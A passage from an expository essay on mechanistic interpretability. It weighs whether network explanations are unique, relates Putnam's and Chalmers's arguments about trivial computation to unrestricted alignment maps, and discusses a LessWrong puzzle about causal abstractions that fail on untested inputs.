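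Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving any component out. They also recommend testing explanations against several criteria, as Vilas and colleagues propose in a framework based on cognitive neuroscience. These requirements would exclude some competing explanations, but neither guarantees that only one will remain.

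Uniqueness may be too strict a requirement. Méloux and colleagues compare non-unique explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics. The first derives an object's path from a condition on the whole path, while the second describes how position and momentum change from moment to moment. Both make the same predictions, so no experiment can decide between them. Philosophers call this contrastive underdetermination.

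The comparison with physics may be too pessimistic. Physicists can usually translate one formulation into the other, so some would regard them as a single theory in two notations. But explanations that put left equality in different parts of a network often make different predictions about what happens when we disable one of those parts. Méloux and colleagues also note that many interpretability problems are computationally very hard, but that is a separate obstacle, because the evidence could favour one explanation even if nobody could find it in a reasonable time.

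### Explanations at different levels

Explanatory pluralists hold that several explanations can be true together because they serve different purposes or describe different levels. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues on these grounds against assuming that each network has "One True Decomposition". A neuron's firing, for example, can be a single step in one mechanism and also the result of a lower-level mechanism involving ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. The paper suggests judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

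How much uniqueness researchers expect affects how they interpret their results. For example, sparse autoencoders produce finer or coarser features depending on their settings. Many people take this as a sign that the true features have not yet been found, but Williams and colleagues reply that there may be no single correct level of detail.

A small network from Geiger, Harding and Icard shows how two levels fit together. Its inputs are numbers, and two of its hidden units compute

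ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1)

If x1 is 5 and x2 is 3, the units hold 2 and 0. They hold the same value, 0, only when x1 equals x2. We can therefore say the network subtracts the inputs in both directions or that it checks whether they are equal. Both descriptions are true, and the second summarises the first.

Pluralism doesn't reconcile the comparing and direct networks in the same way, because those two explanations are at the same level and disagree about whether left equality affects the output. We can check whether two explanations are compatible by trying to write a more detailed one that includes both. This works for subtraction and equality, and it would work for two different subspaces if the network stored left equality in both.

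### Does a rock compute?

Philosophers debated a similar problem about physical systems long before DAS. If a system performs a computation whenever some mapping pairs its physical states with computational states, then almost any system may count as performing it. Hilary Putnam published the best-known version of this argument in 1988, and Chalmers (1996) reconstructs and answers it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*

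A finite-state automaton is a list of states with rules for moving between them. Take one that has no inputs and alternates between A and B, and a rock that we watch from 12:00 to 12:07. Putnam's argument is then:

1. Divide the seven minutes into seven intervals. The rock's exact physical state keeps changing and never repeats, so each interval has its own set of states, s1 to s7.
2. Let a mean "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and let b mean "s2, s4 or s6".
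3. Map a to A and b to B.

Under this mapping, the rock goes through the states ABABABA, as the automaton does. The same method works for any automaton without inputs, so every rock would implement all of them. If implementing the right automaton were enough to have a mind, rocks would have minds.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the philosopher John Searle made the related claim that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its moving molecules had the same structure as the program. He accepted that a tighter definition of computation would probably exclude walls, but thought the deeper problem was that a physical state counts as computational only because an observer assigns it that role. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) still lists both arguments among the challenges to computational theories of mind.

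### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers answers that, to implement a computation, the rock must also make the right transitions in circumstances that didn't occur. Whenever it is in a state that we map to A, however it got there, it must move to one that we map to B. Putnam's mapping describes only what happened in those seven minutes. If the morning had been slightly warmer, the rock could have entered states that the mapping doesn't cover.

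This requirement is fairly easy to meet. Chalmers shows that any system with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set implements every automaton without inputs. Automata with inputs are harder to implement, but a system can do it if it has a dial, records every input and gives the right outputs. For example, one device might always output 0, while another tests whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way. With a dial and a record of its inputs, the first device would implement the second without ever testing whether a number is prime.

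Chalmers therefore turns to automata whose states have several parts. Each part must correspond to its own physical region, and the rules must hold for every combination of their values. A fake implementation is still possible if every part stores a copy of all the others, but with three parts the system triples in size at each step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. No realistic system could grow this much, but Chalmers counts the logical possibility as a flaw in the definition.

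### How far the analogy with alignment maps goes

The theorem about unrestricted alignment maps is very similar to Chalmers's result about recorded inputs. Both require a system that gives the right outputs and has a different internal state for every input. The mapping then turns this state, which records the input, into whatever values the algorithm needs. The construction behind the theorem also resembles the fake implementation with several parts, since each new coordinate alone identifies the whole input.

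Two of Chalmers's defences against Putnam's triviality argument don't rule out unrestricted alignment maps. The first requires a mapping to support counterfactuals. Putnam's mapping fails this test because it covers only one run, but an unrestricted alignment map passes because it gives the right output for every combination of base and source inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument. The second defence is that the construction needs a system that keeps growing. The theorem avoids this need by treating activations as exact real numbers, each of which can hold unlimited information. In practice, finite precision and the size of the map limit the construction.

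Requiring each variable to have its own physical region would exclude the constructed map, but it would also exclude most alignments that DAS finds, because rotated directions share neurons. Chalmers suggests that a weaker form of independence might be enough but does not specify it. Researchers face a similar question when they decide how flexible an alignment map may be.

Searle's objection is weaker here. The researcher chooses the map and the algorithm, but the network then determines whether the swaps succeed. Chalmers gives Searle the same kind of reply, and readily accepts that one system can implement several automata. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, argues that theories designed to block universal implementation still allow a weaker result, which he later describes as the problem of simultaneous implementation. That is closer to the usual situation in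 interpretability, where a network matches several algorithms but not all of them. Ruling out some algorithms is enough to refute the charge that computation is trivial, but it doesn't establish which algorithm explains the network's behaviour.

### Implementation without explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept a very permissive definition of implementation. A network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network after a reversible change of variables from some permitted class. They would permit every reversible change, because even a strange one gives, in principle, control over the network. By this definition, the direct network implements the comparing algorithm.

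They add that a true claim about implementation may explain very little. An explanation has to help researchers who usually see only a small sample of a network's behaviour, want to know what further training will do to it, and study tasks that nobody has fully specified. If the variables in the map are not part of how the network works, there is no reason to expect the network to process two matching arrows the way it processes two matching shapes.

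This position is consistent, but it makes "implements" a risky word. If a researcher places no limit on the map, reporting that a network implements an algorithm tells us almost nothing about the network beyond its ability to do the task. Geiger, Harding and Icard don't give a general rule for which maps are explanatory, and they expect the answer to differ between tasks and between brains and artificial networks.

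### A puzzle about untested inputs

An alignment can mislead even when the map is very simple. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with two inputs, X1 and X2. An intermediate variable X3 copies X1, and the output X5 copies X3. X2 has no effect on the output, but the only inputs considered are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

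The proposed algorithm is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. We correctly align Y2 with X3 and Y3 with X5, but align Y1 with X2, the irrelevant input.

| Input (X1, X2) | Intervention | Network: X2, X3, X5 | Chain: Y1, Y2, Y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | none | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0, 0 | set X3 and Y2 to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | set X3 and Y2 to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
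| 1, 0 | none | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first four rows match, so the chain passes as a causal abstraction, although it wrongly implies that X2 causes the output. The mistake appears only in the last row, which uses an input outside the original set.

One commenter showed that a similar problem can arise for any algorithm and any finite set of tested inputs. Suppose one network doubles every number, while another doubles 1, 2 and 3 but outputs 0 for anything larger. If we test only 1, 2 and 3, an algorithm that doubles its input fits both networks. For an input of 4 it predicts 8, which is right for the first network and wrong for the second.

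To infer the answer for 4 from the first three, we need an assumption that excludes networks like the second one. Knowing that the network is a linear function of its input would be enough, because its outputs for two inputs would then determine all the others. A feed-forward ReLU network is linear, up to a constant, across inputs that activate the same units. If the same units are active for 2 and 100, they are active for every number in between, so a network that doubles 2 and 100 must also double the 97 whole numbers between them. Language models are not linear in this way, so researchers studying them usually have to assume that new inputs go through the same mechanism as the tested ones, and can support that assumption only with further tests.

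The post's author agreed with the commenter but found the result unsurprising. The author urged researchers to think harder about which assumptions would make their methods reasonable. The author's own complaint was that the chain misdescribes the mechanism even on the two original inputs.

Another commenter defended explanations that hold only for a narrow range of inputs, because a network may learn a mechanism that works in typical cases but fails on adversarial ones. Such an explanation should state its conditions, here that X1 equals X2. The author replied that the condition makes the predictions correct but doesn't make the explanation good. That seems right if the aim is to describe the mechanism. With the condition attached, the chain predicts the output and shows that we can control it through X3, but X2 still doesn't cause the output, as a single run on (1, 0) would show.
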